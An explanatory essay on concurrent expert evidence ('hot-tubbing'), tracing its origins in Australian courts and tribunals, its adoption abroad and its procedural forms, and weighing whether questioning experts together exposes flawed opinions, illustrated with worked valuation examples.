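# Concurrent expert evidence ("hot-tubbing"): how it works and whether it exposes flaws in complex testimony

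## What concurrent evidence is and why Australian courts adopted it

Concurrent expert evidence, nicknamed "hot-tubbing", is a way of hearing expert witnesses at a trial. The opposing sides' experts take the oath together, sit together, and deal with one disputed issue before moving to the next. Australian courts and tribunals developed the procedure from the 1980s, mainly for civil cases that a judge decides without a jury, and courts in England, Canada, Singapore and the United States later adopted it to varying degrees. "Hot-tubbing" can also mean only the freest form of the procedure, in which the experts discuss each issue in one session, usually with the judge leading, and may be free to question each other. In a more restrained form, called back-to-back evidence, the experts also take the oath together and go issue by issue, but the lawyers question each of them in turn.

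Suppose a warehouse owner claims on an insurance policy after a flood, and the case depends on where the water came from. Each side hires a hydrologist. Under the traditional procedure, called sequential evidence, the owner's hydrologist testifies alone, and the insurer's lawyer then questions her in cross-examination. The insurer's hydrologist testifies only when the insurer presents its case, after other witnesses have appeared. If he says something the first hydrologist could refute, she may have left long ago. With concurrent evidence, the two sit side by side. The judge asks where the water came from, the first expert answers, the second explains where he disagrees, and the first can reply at once. The lawyers still cross-examine the experts, but with both present.

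Justice Steven Rares, who used concurrent evidence as a barrister and then as a judge, makes two claims for it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"* (2017). He says it narrows disputes, because experts who confer find that they disagree about less than their reports suggest. He also says it discourages bad answers, because each expert testifies beside a colleague who can recognise one. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second, since experts can agree on a point and both be wrong.

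### The expert, the judge and the joint statement

Ordinary witnesses testify to what they saw or heard, while expert witnesses may also give opinions. As Justice Rachel Pepper explains in the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales paper *'Hot-Tubbing'* (2015), the state's evidence law generally bars opinion but admits it from a person whose specialised knowledge comes from training, study or experience. The expert must set out the assumptions behind the opinion and the reasoning from them to the conclusion.

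The court needs an expert because the person weighing the opinion usually lacks that knowledge. In Australian civil cases, this person is nearly always a judge. The legal scholar Gary Edmond records in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) that most Australian jurisdictions had effectively abolished the civil jury by the late 1980s. He adds that Australian judges, unlike American ones, did not develop strict rules for excluding doubtful expert evidence. They tend to admit it and then decide how much weight to give it. They therefore have good reason to care about how experts give their evidence.

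One side pays the expert, but the expert's paramount duty is to the court. Australian courts wrote this duty into guidelines and codes of conduct from the late 1990s, which state that experts are not advocates for a party. Courts also began to order opposing experts to meet before the trial, usually without lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and, briefly, why. The disputed points then become the agenda for the session in court.

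### What judges disliked about sequential evidence

Complaints about partisan experts are much older than concurrent evidence. Sir George Jessel, an English judge, said in 1876 that he had once been counsel in a case where the solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding one who supported the client. The court heard only from that expert and did not know about the others. Peter McClellan, who became the procedure's best-known promoter as Chief Judge of the Land and Environment Court, argued in a passage that Pepper quotes that only an extraordinary witness would admit under cross-examination that his view was wrong and the client's fee wasted. That court had a particular problem because the pool of experts in its field is small, and an expert who hopes to be hired again has a motive to please. Lawyers call this tendency adversarial bias, and psychologists call it adversarial allegiance.

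In 1999 Ian Freckelton, Prasuna Reddy and Hugh Selby surveyed Australian judges about expert evidence. According to Rares, 35% of the judges named bias as the most serious problem, and the same share named the way experts' evidence was presented or tested. The second group included judges who cited poor questioning by the expert's own side (14%), poor cross-examination (11%) and the experts' difficult language (10%). The survey recorded judges' perceptions, and Edmond has criticised it in a separate article. Controlled experiments that directly tested for adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to favour the side that hired them, came later.

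Justice Garry Downes, a president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the federal body that reviewed government decisions, disagreed with judges who saw partisanship as the root of the problem. In the tribunal's *A Brief History of Concurrent Evidence* (2004), he argued that experts would seldom agree on everything however neutral they tried to be. Cases that reach court tend to be ones where the discipline itself is divided.

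A second complaint was the delay between the opposing experts' testimony. The Federal Court told the Australian Law Reform Commission, in a passage that Downes reproduces, that the gap could be "up to several weeks". By the time the second expert testified, the judge had heard a lot of other evidence, and the questions were often framed differently. The American writer Michael Devitt, whom Pepper cites, compared the result to a boxing match in which the first boxer hits a punching bag in front of the judges, the second hits the same bag a week later, and the judges name a winner after some months.

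Another problem was that lawyers controlled the questions without always understanding the subject. Rares recalls a famous cross-examination by the English barrister Norman Birkett, who opened by asking a fire assessor for the coefficient of expansion of brass. The witness could not answer and lost all credibility. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and later critics pointed out that Birkett had not given the proportions, which a better witness might have asked for. The court learned little about the fire from the exchange. Experts who had been through similar cross-examinations complained that advocates twisted their views, and some no longer wished to assist courts.

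The last complaint concerns disagreements that were not real. Rares writes that in his years at the Bar, opposing experts often differed only because the sides that hired them had given them different assumptions. Nobody had asked either expert whether he would reach the other's conclusion on the other's assumptions. Instead, they argued about the assumptions, which was largely pointless because neither knew the facts on which those depended.

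Rares gives an example from a 2016 Federal Court judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Cassimatis (No 8)*. One question was whether a financial adviser had properly assessed its clients' risk of losing their homes. Professor Valentine included the family home in the investment portfolio when he analysed the risk, and Mr McMaster left it out. During their concurrent evidence it became clear that they were answering different questions. Valentine was assessing the risk of all the assets together, while McMaster was assessing the risk that the other investments would fail so badly that the client had to sell the home, which meant excluding it from the portfolio. Both acknowledged the difference, and Justice Edelman found that they then generally agreed about the right analysis. The example shows a dispute narrowing, but it is little evidence that the process exposes weak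 analysis, since each man's method suited the question he had in mind.

Another remedy was for courts to appoint a single neutral expert. Jessel had considered this but found it very difficult to identify an unbiased one. Downes added that where a discipline is divided, choosing the expert may decide the answer, and that well-advised parties will bring their own experts anyway, so that "two experts are replaced by three". The Land and Environment Court tried the idea under McClellan. It had 171 court-appointed experts between March 2004 and April 2005, but none in 2010. Rares links that decline to the growth of concurrent evidence, while Pepper attributes it partly to doubts about fairness and partly to the court's use of commissioners with specialist knowledge.

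### From Spika Trading to the Federal Court Rules

The earliest firmly dated use is *Spika Trading*, a flood-damage insurance case that Justice Rogers heard in the Supreme Court of New South Wales in 1985. The barrister and scholar Ian Freckelton, in *Concurrent Evidence in Perspective*, calls it "arguably" the origin of the practice. Two parties called five hydrologists between them, who sat in the body of the courtroom. Rogers let them comment on and disagree with one another's evidence. He said afterwards that they had explained the technical problems successfully, and counsel agreed that this had shortened the hearing.

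Lord Justice Jackson (2016), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, instead says that the practice began in the Competition Tribunal (formerly the Trade Practices Tribunal) and that the Supreme Court of New South Wales took it up afterwards. That order can be right only if the tribunal started using it before 1985. Rares more cautiously credits Justice Lockhart, the tribunal's president, with a leading part in introducing the technique, and calls *Spika Trading* one of its first uses in a court. The tribunal decision that both Freckelton and Edmond cite did not appear in the law reports until 1995.

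Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as concurrent evidence. Lockhart's version was more formal than Rogers's. In the 1995 decision, which Edmond quotes, the tribunal wanted to remove the four economists "from the adversary process as far as possible". After all the other evidence was complete, the economists took the oath one immediately after another. Each gave an oral account of his or her opinion, and then each commented on the other three opinions. Counsel then cross-examined them, and could either finish with one expert before starting on the next or put one subject to several experts before moving to another. The whole process took three and a half hours. This procedure is a more likely ancestor of the later court rules than the one in *Spika Trading*.

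By 1992 Sir Laurence Street was also using concurrent evidence in arbitrations and had published his standard directions. But it was still far from routine. Lockhart (1994), in *Handling Trade Practices Cases*, described how the Federal Court dealt with economists and did not mention joint sessions. He wrote that experts gave evidence like other witnesses, usually towards the end of a party's case. The court's rules already allowed a judge to receive an economist's opinion as argument instead of evidence, and Lockhart favoured this because the economist would feel less obliged to support the side that had called him.

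Opinion more widely was turning against adversarial litigation. In 1996, Lord Woolf's inquiry into civil justice in England criticised the growth of a litigation support industry. Edmond traces the Australian codes of conduct partly to that inquiry, though he notes that Australia did not get concurrent evidence from England. The Australian Law Reform Commission had begun its *Review of the federal civil justice system* in November 1995, after concerns that proceedings were becoming excessively adversarial. In 1998, while the review was under way, the Federal Court acted on its own, amending its rules to make hot tubs easier to order and issuing guidelines on the expert's duty to the court.

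The Commission's report, *Managing Justice*, published in February 2000, called for courts to encourage panels of experts "wherever appropriate" (Recommendation 67). It also asked the Family Court and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to adopt procedures modelled on the Federal Court's rules. The Commission was therefore promoting a practice that was already in the Federal Court's rules. In its June 2003 response, the government observed that almost half of the report's 138 recommendations concerned procedure, which was mainly for the federal courts and tribunals to settle (Australian Law Reform Commission, 2015).

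The Administrative Appeals Tribunal began using concurrent evidence at about the time of the report. In 2001 it heard a dispute over the boundary of Coonawarra, a prestigious wine region, with separate panels that included grape growers, soil scientists and historians. More unusually, it also tried the procedure on everyday claims. Downes said in 2004 that the Federal Court had designed its hot tubs for leading experts debating major controversies in big cases, whereas his tribunal was asking doctors about injuries and medical conditions.

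The Supreme Court of New South Wales introduced joint conferences of experts for professional negligence cases in 1999. McClellan then made concurrent evidence a regular practice in the Land and Environment Court, and brought it to the Supreme Court when he became Chief Judge at Common Law there. By 2015 Pepper described it as the norm in her court. It has remained rarer in criminal trials. Rares reports some use before judges sitting alone, with the consent of both sides, but doubts whether a court could impose it on an unwilling defendant in a jury trial.

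### Adoption outside Australia

England adopted concurrent evidence after Jackson, who was reviewing the cost of civil litigation, visited Australia in 2009. Judges in New South Wales told him that the procedure saved time and money. He recommended a pilot, limited to cases in which the parties, experts, lawyers and judge all consented, and it started in Manchester's specialist courts in 2010. Since 1 April 2013, the civil procedure rules have allowed a judge to order the procedure without consent, although Judge David Waksman, who oversaw the pilot, thought it wise to obtain consent anyway. Uptake was patchy. In 2016 Jackson found one circuit judge, hearing mostly construction disputes, who usually used hot-tubbing, and other judges and practitioners who had never had the chance to try it.

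Canada acted partly in response to a scandal over Charles Smith, a pathologist whose flawed evidence about children's deaths had led to wrongful convictions. A 2008 inquiry in Ontario examined the work of Smith, who had believed that his job was to support the prosecution. The Federal Courts amended their rules in 2010 to let judges order experts to confer, write a joint statement and testify as a panel. Ontario changed its rules the same year, and Pepper describes them as providing for the pre-trial meeting and joint statement. Singapore ran a six-month pilot in its lower courts in 2011 and amended its Supreme Court rules in 2012, but it requires the parties to agree. New Zealand has a looser link, through a code of conduct for experts that its courts share with Australia's. Representatives of Australian chief justices drew up the code, which includes duties to confer and to produce a joint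 report.

In the United States, the use of concurrent evidence has depended on individual judges. Judge Woodlock, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, heard about the method from an Australian judge, Peter Heerey, and used it in several trials without juries. In 2003 he and two colleagues questioned two political scientists together in a case about whether new electoral districts violated minority voting rights. Judge Laro of the Tax Court sat at a large table with three experts in *Rovakat* (2011) to discuss whether some currency transactions had any purpose besides avoiding tax. He used the method again in *Crimi* (2013), a dispute over the value of a parcel of land. Judge Illston, in northern California, has had opposing experts testify back to back on difficult issues in competition cases.

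Supporters in the United States argue that judges can use concurrent evidence under the general discretion that the federal rules give them over the order and questioning of witnesses. The obstacle is that the United States has kept civil juries. Lawyers have a right to object before jurors hear improper testimony, and a free-flowing conversation between experts leaves them little time to do so. Megan Yarnall, one of the American writers Pepper discusses, therefore proposed starting with trials before a judge alone and with depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial.

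## How a session is prepared and run

Two official texts set out the procedure in detail. One is the Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016), which has a code of conduct for experts and guidelines on concurrent evidence attached. The 2016 version is still in force, according to the court's official list, *Practice Notes*. The other is Practice Direction 35, published by the Ministry of Justice, which supplements the English rules on experts. Paragraph 11 covers concurrent evidence, and its wording has changed since 2013, including on what lawyers may do once the judge has finished asking questions.

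### From separate reports to an agenda

Each expert first writes a separate report. In the Federal Court, the report must identify the questions the expert was asked and attach the instructions. The court would like the parties to try to agree on the questions, facts and assumptions before they hire experts, which would prevent the kind of false disagreement that Rares saw at the Bar. In England, if expert opinion on a question varies, the report must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for the author's own view. The parties then exchange reports.

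The experts then meet. In the Federal Court, the court may appoint a neutral facilitator for the meeting. Lawyers do not attend unless the court orders otherwise, and they must not encourage an expert to withhold agreement. The code of conduct requires experts to try to agree and forbids them to follow any instruction to avoid agreement. They can meet after submitting their final reports or while they are still forming their opinions. If they meet before finalising their reports, the court may have them exchange drafts first and finish the reports afterwards.

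The English rules are slightly looser. The experts need not meet unless the court tells them to, and lawyers may attend if the court orders it or if all the parties and experts agree. Lawyers who do attend should normally speak only to answer the experts' questions or to advise on the law. Under rule 35.12 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, nobody may refer at the trial to what the experts said in their discussion unless the parties agree. The judge therefore learns what the experts agreed but not how they reached agreement, although an expert who has significantly changed an opinion must explain why in a note to the joint statement.

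In English litigation, experts must sign the joint statement within seven days of their discussion, and they do not need the parties' permission to sign. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body, includes a sample statement in its *Guidelines for Witness Conferencing in International Arbitration* (2019), written for disputes that go to private arbitration instead of court. In the sample, two experts agree that interest on a debt should be compound but disagree about whether the rate should be 3% or 8%. Each gives reasons and replies to the other. The institute also recommends that experts note whether a disagreement comes from different facts, different legal arguments or different opinions.

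The disagreements then become the agenda. In the warehouse case, the two hydrologists might agree on how deep the water was and when it arrived, but not on whether it came from the river or a blocked drain. Only the source of the water would then go on the agenda. This saves time, but if both experts have made the same mistake about the depth, nobody is likely to raise it in the session. The Australian guidelines give lawyers more scope to raise it, because a list of issues does not limit what they may ask in cross-examination.

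An English judge can write the agenda or let the parties agree on one, subject to the judge's approval. The Civil Justice Council, an official body that advises on the English civil courts, reported in *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016) that several judges preferred to write the agenda themselves. Parties tended to list too many issues, either out of caution or to give their expert more time to impress the court.

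A judge can order concurrent evidence at any point up to the trial itself. Judge Waksman told the Council that it was best to raise the question early, but that a judge would have a much clearer picture by the pre-trial review, after seeing the joint statement. A late order can be hard on the experts, some of whom learned only on the day that they would be testifying together. The Council proposed that experts receive a copy of the order at once, with a plain-English explanation.

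### In the courtroom

In the Federal Court, the session often takes place after both sides' ordinary witnesses have finished testifying. The judge explains the procedure, and the experts take the oath together and sit together with their papers to hand. Each may begin with a short summary of their opinion and the main disagreements.

Under the English procedure, the judge then takes the first item on the agenda. In the warehouse case, the judge would ask the owner's hydrologist where the water came from and could follow up on her answer. At any suitable point, the judge may invite the insurer's hydrologist to comment or question her. He then gives his own view, and the judge may invite her to comment or question him.

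The lawyers may then test whether an expert's view is correct, ask for clarification, or bring out evidence that the discussion missed. Finally, the judge may summarise each expert's position and ask them to confirm or correct the summary. The court then moves on to the second issue. Some judges go through the whole agenda before the lawyers ask any questions, which the English text also permits. The Australian guidelines provide for the experts to give closing summaries, in case anyone has changed an opinion or needs to clarify it.

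The first English version, from 2013, gave lawyers less room. They were not to ask about matters the session had already fully explored, and full cross-examination was generally "neither necessary nor appropriate". The Council worried that a party might lose the chance to test the other side's expert. One lawyer told it that a judge had refused cross-examination on points he thought the experts had agreed in their joint statement. If the statement was misleading, or an expert had agreed without considering some important fact, the mistake could end up in the judgment.

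Even so, the Council's own draft kept both restrictions. The current text has neither, and it provides that the judge "will" invite the lawyers' questions, where the 2013 version provided only that lawyers "may" ask them. The judge can still modify the procedure, so lawyers have no absolute right to cross-examine at length, but the rule no longer discourages it.

During an ordinary cross-examination, a lawyer can ask the expert on their own side for technical advice. Nicola Cohen of the Academy of Experts pointed out to the Council that this is impossible while that expert is in the hot tub too. The lawyer cannot consult the expert during an overnight adjournment either, because the expert is still in the middle of giving evidence.

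### Four forms of concurrent evidence

The Council used "concurrent expert evidence" for any procedure in which the experts take the oath together. The revised English practice direction reserves the phrase for hot-tubbing and treats other issue-by-issue evidence separately, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017). The table uses the Council's wider sense and also includes the version found in arbitration.

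| Form | Who asks the questions | Whether experts may question each other | What lawyers may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-to-back evidence | The lawyers, taking one expert at a time on each issue; the judge may add questions | The procedure has no step for it | Examine and cross-examine in the usual way on every issue |
| Judge-led hot-tubbing | The judge first, then the lawyers | Yes, if the judge invites it | Test or clarify the experts' answers and raise omitted points |
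| Hybrid | The judge and the lawyers, usually in separate stages | Yes, if the judge allows it | Cross-examine fully before or after the joint session, sometimes within a time limit |
| Witness conferencing in arbitration | The arbitrators, the experts or the lawyers, depending on the version | Central to the expert-led version; possible in the arbitrator-led one; no step for it in the lawyer-led one | Question the other side's expert and invite their own to respond |

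In back-to-back evidence, both experts finish with the first issue before either begins on the second. English courts have also long heard experts from the same discipline one after the other, but in that ordinary practice each takes the oath separately and deals with every issue before the next expert starts. Back-to-back evidence suits long lists of separate items, such as the defects in a building. Judge David Grant, who hears construction cases and sat on the Council's working group, considered it a highly efficient use of court time.

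Judge-led hot-tubbing also varies between courtrooms. Grant prefers to ask one expert to comment on the other's evidence and does not usually let them question each other directly, though other judges do. A weak analysis may face a harder test if a fellow expert can choose the question, so a report that a judge "used a hot tub" is incomplete unless it says whether the experts could question each other.

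The clearest example of a hybrid is an order that Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart made in January 2016 for *Fluor v ZPMC*, a dispute about steel piles for an offshore wind farm. For each topic, the two experts would first summarise their opinions and say where they disagreed. Counsel would then cross-examine them. At the end, the judge would question the experts together again, asking each to name the real point in dispute and explain why the other was wrong. For each discipline, the order allowed two hours for the first joint stage, four for cross-examination (more than half the total) and an hour and a half for the last stage.

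By this classification, the Australian guidelines also describe something close to a hybrid. Both the judge and the lawyers question the experts on each issue. A lawyer may sometimes cross-examine one expert alone in the traditional way, after which the judge may ask the others to comment. The parties are supposed to consider in advance whether cross-examination should happen during the session or after it. An Australian hot tub can therefore include much more cross-examination than the 2013 English rule envisaged.

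Arbitration has the widest range. CIArb offers three model procedures, which arbitrators can mix:

- In a conference led by the arbitrators, they question the experts on the list of disagreements and may let them discuss any point among themselves. The lawyers ask their questions afterwards.
- In a conference led by the experts, the experts work through the list and question each other about the strengths and weaknesses of their views. The arbitrators step in only to keep order or to make sure that everyone is heard, and then ask questions of their own before the lawyers do.
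- In a conference led by the lawyers, each lawyer questions the other side's expert and can ask his or her own expert to reply at once.

The arbitrators may ask questions at any time in all three. They may also know the subject, since parties sometimes choose an engineer to decide an engineering dispute. The institute suggests that arbitrators with such expertise may be best placed to lead the questioning. Few judges have that expertise. The Civil Justice Council also heard that arbitrators have a commercial reason to prepare thoroughly, because their future work depends on their reputation. Success in arbitration is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work for a judge with no technical training.

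### When the rules advise against it

The Federal Court decides case by case whether to use concurrent evidence, after considering the parties' views. Its guidelines include a mild warning that concurrent evidence may not help the judge in patent cases where the whole dispute depends on conflicts within a field of expertise, though the court does not rule it out. Under the guidelines, cooperation is essential, including from the lawyers. Without it, the process may fail and even delay the case.

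The Council set out more specific criteria in a draft guidance note for judges. The firmest is that concurrent evidence will generally be inappropriate when an expert's competence, independence or credibility is seriously challenged, at least on that question. CIArb explains that the other expert can say what is wrong with a calculation but may have nothing useful to say about whether the person who made it is biased or properly qualified. The usual solution is a hybrid, in which a lawyer cross-examines the expert about the challenge and the joint session covers the technical issues.

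Australian judges promoted concurrent evidence partly because they thought experts were too partisan, yet the English draft sends open accusations of partisanship back to cross-examination. The two positions are compatible if the joint session is meant to restrain ordinary loyalty to a client, and cross-examination is meant to deal with an expert whom the other side regards as unfit to testify at all. But a judge who relies on the joint session alone has no dedicated stage for finding out which kind of expert is testifying.

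The draft's second group of criteria concerns the balance between the experts: whether they have similar seniority and qualifications, whether they dislike each other, and whether one side has many more of them. An expert who answered the Council's survey had seen a colleague defer to a more senior one. The barrister Alex Gunning, who had used the method in arbitrations, thought the danger was exaggerated, since an expert who cannot defend his views beside a rival would probably also do badly under cross-examination. That is a fair reply about experts who are weak in general, though it is less convincing about one who would stand up to a lawyer but not to a former superior. CIArb notes that in some cultures it is improper for a junior person to contradict a senior one, and warns arbitrators not to mistake inexperience at giving evidence for a poor opinion.

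A judge who leads the questioning has to understand the reports and how they differ before the session starts. Edwards-Stuart compared the work to preparing notes for a cross-examination in every discipline, and Grant said that many judges do not have the time. Under the draft, one consideration is therefore whether the judge has, or can acquire, enough familiarity with the subject. One way to acquire it is a "teach-in", a basic lesson on the science before the hearing, given by a neutral adviser or the parties' own experts. The judge may also need a transcript, since it is hard to ask questions and take notes at the same time. In 2016 a transcriber cost about £800 to £850 a day, before printed copies, which can be too much for a small case.

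The judges disagreed about whether hot-tubbing suits complex cases. One told the Council that it would be very dangerous in a case about cutting-edge science, engineering or medicine, but should be the default for valuations. Grant thought it could suit very technically complex cases, because the judge could establish the basics before turning to the disputed points. Waksman could not think of any area where it was inherently unsuitable. The draft does not fully adopt any of these views. It lists valuations, building defects, boundary disputes and professional negligence among the promising cases, and recommends hot-tubbing for medical negligence only "depending upon the complexity of the issues".

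### Keeping the session fair

Concurrent evidence is a conversation, without the fixed turns of sequential evidence, so a judge can favour one expert without meaning to. The Federal Court of Australia makes the judge responsible for stopping one expert from overwhelming or overshadowing another. Under the Council's more detailed draft, judges should consider whether they are putting equivalent questions to each expert, or at least giving each an equivalent chance to deal with the issue. They should also alternate who answers first.

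The order in which experts speak can matter. One expert told the Council that he had sat first in a row of three, with both of the others on the opposing side. They responded to his evidence, but he had no opportunity to answer them until he interrupted and asked the judge for one. Arbitrators sometimes use a chess clock to control speaking time, although CIArb does not think fairness requires every witness to have exactly the same amount.

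Seating is another safeguard. Most courtrooms have a witness box for one person, so judges have put experts in the jury box, at the lawyers' bench or at a table brought in for the day. Under the draft, the layout should give the experts equal stature and equal access to the judge. The draft does not specify whether experts should make opening statements. The Australian guidelines allow them, but Waksman and Mr Justice Roth, another English judge with experience of the method, saw a danger that experts would sound like advocates for the side that hired them.

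Under the draft, judges would also decide when lawyers can question the experts. The Council suggested that judges consider allowing questions after each topic, because a lawyer who has to wait until the end may lose the chance to test a particular answer.

### One name for several procedures

These differences limit what anyone can conclude from a report that hot-tubbing worked. If the insurer's hydrologist admits in court that he never inspected the drain, he might be answering the judge, the other hydrologist or a lawyer in cross-examination. If a full cross-examination followed the joint session, as some respondents to the Council's survey reported, he might have made the same admission under sequential evidence. Findings about such a hybrid may therefore not hold for a session in which the judge asked nearly all the questions, or for back-to-back evidence, where the experts never question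 each other.

The procedure that hot-tubbing replaces also varies by country. The long gap between opposing experts' testimony troubled Australian judges, but it was rare in England, where the second expert usually testified directly after the first. An improvement in Australia might come largely from closing that gap, in which case an English court would have less to gain from hot-tubbing.

One of the Council's criteria for hot-tubbing is whether it is likely to narrow the experts' disagreement. A judge who follows this criterion will use hot-tubbing where narrowing is already likely and will send disputes over an expert's honesty or competence to cross-examination. A high rate of agreement in the hot-tubbed cases would therefore partly reflect how the judge selected them.

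## Why questioning experts together might expose a flaw, or hide one

Supporters offer several explanations for why a joint session should reveal a weak opinion. Each depends on an assumption about how experts or judges behave.

The benefits claimed for concurrent evidence vary. A session might leave the experts with less to dispute, help the judge understand their opinions better, or make the final decision more accurate. It can do one of these without the others. For example, a judge can understand both opinions well and still prefer the worse one.

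### Questions from someone who knows the subject

A lawyer cross-examining a hydrologist may not know which step of her analysis is weak, but the opposing hydrologist probably does. One expert told Edmond in an interview that a colleague's questions might therefore bring out something that nobody else's would.

This assumes that experts will challenge each other. Edmond conducted more than fifty formal interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court staff in New South Wales, and some interviewees doubted that they would. A barrister told him that experts in the witness box were more likely to ask each other for a pencil than to point out a mistake. One expert thought it inappropriate to challenge another's beliefs, and a second said he very rarely volunteered information. Edmond selected these remarks because they expressed doubts missing from the judges' speeches, so they do not show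 how common such reluctance is.

Asking good questions is also a skill, and an expert who knows exactly where the flaw is may still let the witness avoid it. The economist Henry Ergas feared that economists with no training in cross-examination would seldom approach a hot tub in a structured way. Rares summarised his criticisms in a 2010 paper on the Federal Court of Australia's website.

Comparing concurrent with sequential evidence can overstate the benefit of questioning experts together. Edmond notes that opposing experts often sit in the courtroom during ordinary testimony and have access to the reports and transcripts. They can pass questions to the lawyer on their side, who may garble a technical question but may also press it harder than a polite colleague would.

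### A reply before the subject changes

Rares argues that an expert is less likely to obscure an answer if a colleague can expose the evasion at once. He also sees a benefit when an answer is sound but the lawyer does not understand it. The lawyer may suspect the witness of dodging the question and waste time pursuing the point. In a joint session, the lawyer can ask the other expert whether the answer makes sense.

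Edmond doubts that this changes how experts behave. He asks whether moving them a few yards and letting them respond in the same session, instead of a day or a week later, would make a demonstrable difference. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim about deterrence, but it has less force against the complaint about long gaps between the experts' evidence, since a shorter gap can help the judge even if both experts say what they would have said anyway.

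Letting experts reply to each other immediately works best for mistakes that another expert can recognise on hearing them. If the problem is in a large spreadsheet, the other expert may need days to find it. Experts who exchange reports before trial have time to check the written analysis, but not a new calculation offered in the session. Ergas worried that time limits would keep the discussion superficial.

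### Answering on the other expert's assumptions

In *Australasian Performing Right Association v Monster Communications* (2006), Rares ordered the experts to write a joint report. They turned out to agree on everything in their reports, provided each accepted the other's assumptions. The court no longer needed expert evidence, only ordinary evidence about which assumptions were true.

Some disagreement usually remains. For example, two valuers might price an office building by capitalising its income, which means dividing the yearly cash flow, assumed to continue indefinitely, by the annual rate of return a buyer would require. Valuer A expects 10 million a year and uses a rate of 10%, which gives 100 million. Valuer B expects 8 million a year and uses 12.5%, which gives 64 million. The source of the 36 million gap can't be identified from the two totals alone.

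The judge asks A to keep his own rate but use B's cash flow. The answer is 8 million divided by 10%, or 80 million. On this calculation, 20 million of the gap comes from a factual dispute about the building's income, which leases and accounts may help to settle. The other 16 million comes from the rate, which depends more on professional judgement about risk.

But if the judge had asked A to change the rate first, A would have divided 10 million by 12.5%, which also gives 80 million. The rate would then account for 20 million of the gap and the cash flow for only 16 million.

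| Yearly cash flow | Value at a rate of 10% | Value at a rate of 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 million | 80 million |
| 8 million | 80 million | 64 million |

Both calculations are correct. Switching to B's cash flow lowers the value by a fifth, and so does switching to B's rate. The first change takes a fifth off 100 million and the second takes a fifth off the remaining 80 million, so whichever is made first looks more important. The judge could average the two orders and attribute 18 million to each dispute, but that split would be a convention. In the session, the experts have identified their two disagreements but have not established a unique share of the gap for each.

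To decide the case, the judge needs to know where the valuers disagree more than how much each disagreement contributes to the gap between their valuations. Once the judge has made a finding on each point, the judge can calculate the value. For example, if the evidence supports a cash flow of 9 million and a rate of 10%, the building is worth 90 million, a figure that neither valuer proposed. The judge now understands the dispute much better, but none of these calculations shows which rate is correct.

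Exchanging assumptions also works only for some kinds of disagreement. In a speech that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006) published, Downes listed five sources of genuine disagreement between experts:

- They may have been given different facts, such as different medical histories for an injured worker.
- Their discipline may be divided on a question, such as whether social isolation contributes to heart disease.
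- They may belong to different schools of thought, as Freudian and non-Freudian psychiatrists do.
- They may have had different careers within one discipline, like animal behaviourists who have worked in zoos and those who have worked in the wild.
- They may apply the same knowledge to the same facts and reach different conclusions.

Downes took his example of the last kind from Hal Sperling, a retired judge. Two experts in a negligence case had looked at the same X-ray. One thought it obvious that a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in the patient's lungs, while the other saw only normal variation. They had no differing assumptions to exchange. Downes thought the trial judge would have to examine the context and the criteria each expert had used.

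### What the two valuers could miss

Now suppose both valuers forgot to deduct 1 million a year for repairs. The correct cash flows are 9 million and 7 million, so A's valuation should be 90 million and B's 56 million. This shared mistake, like the hydrologists' mistake about the depth of the water, never appears on the agenda. Swapping assumptions still gives 80 million, and the judge will overvalue the building by 10 million using A's figures or 8 million using B's.

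The STEPS Centre, a British research centre, suggests grouping a broad range of experts by issue instead of by discipline, so that they question each other's background assumptions. For example, a building surveyor in the session on cash flow might well ask about the repairs. The centre also warns that a court focused on saving time or producing consensus could get the opposite result.

B might also sense a flaw that she cannot explain. From long experience, she feels that A's rate of 10% is too low for this building, but she cannot identify the risk he has overlooked. A gives the judge three plausible reasons for his rate, and B can only say that it looks wrong. A judge who prefers the better-explained opinion will choose A's. Researchers who study AI debate call an extreme version of this problem an "obfuscated argument", in which neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate the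 flaw.

The experts might also reach a false agreement. Suppose B used to work for A, and at the pre-trial meeting she gives way to him on the rate. The joint statement records 10% as agreed, and the dispute shrinks from 36 million to 20 million, with the value now put between 80 and 100 million. If B was originally right about both the cash flow and the rate, the building is worth 64 million, which is outside the new range, but a court that measured success by how far the dispute had narrowed would still count this as a success.

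This can also happen without deference. One expert told Edmond that he always offered to write the joint report and was astonished that the others let him, because "you take control of the whole process". Edmond adds that experts from the same profession, such as three neurosurgeons, may share an interest in keeping a dispute private. If they agree, they can dispose of the claim, face less cross-examination and still collect their fees, and the point is then hard for anyone to reopen.

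Pleatsikas (2019), in *Problems Associated with Joint Expert Reports for “Hot Tubs”*, likewise accepts that the procedure's goals are admirable but argues that it too often fails to achieve them in practice. Rares interprets the agreements much more favourably, writing that experts agree on critical issues so often that they must be retaining their independence from the parties. But one would expect frequent agreement from deferential or self-interested experts as well as independent ones. To tell them apart, a court would need to know whether the agreed answers were right.

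### Whether a colleague's presence deters overstatement

Justice Heerey thought that moving a witness out of the client's camp and next to a respected colleague tended to reduce partisanship. Downes also believed that experts who confront one another are much less likely to behave as adversaries. McClellan, in a 2005 speech that Edmond quotes, said that experts often ended up using first names and that you could feel the tension lift. This informality might make experts readier to concede a point, but it could also make them less willing to embarrass each other.

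A colleague's presence can deter an expert from exaggerating only if the expert knows he is exaggerating. Edmond argues that lawyers often choose experts because their existing views or methods help the client's case. A valuer who has used low rates all his career will defend them sincerely, whoever is sitting beside him. The favourable expert whom Jessel's solicitor eventually found also had no need to exaggerate. The judge, too, has no reliable way to tell whether an expert who refuses to agree is being stubborn for the client's sake or honestly disagrees.

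The deterrent also depends on mutual respect, because experts are unlikely to moderate their opinions to impress someone they regard as incompetent. In *Jetset Properties* (2007), a Land and Environment Court case that Edmond cites, two groups of experts used different methods and data, and each considered the other's useless. The judge found no sign that either side recognised the other's professional competence.

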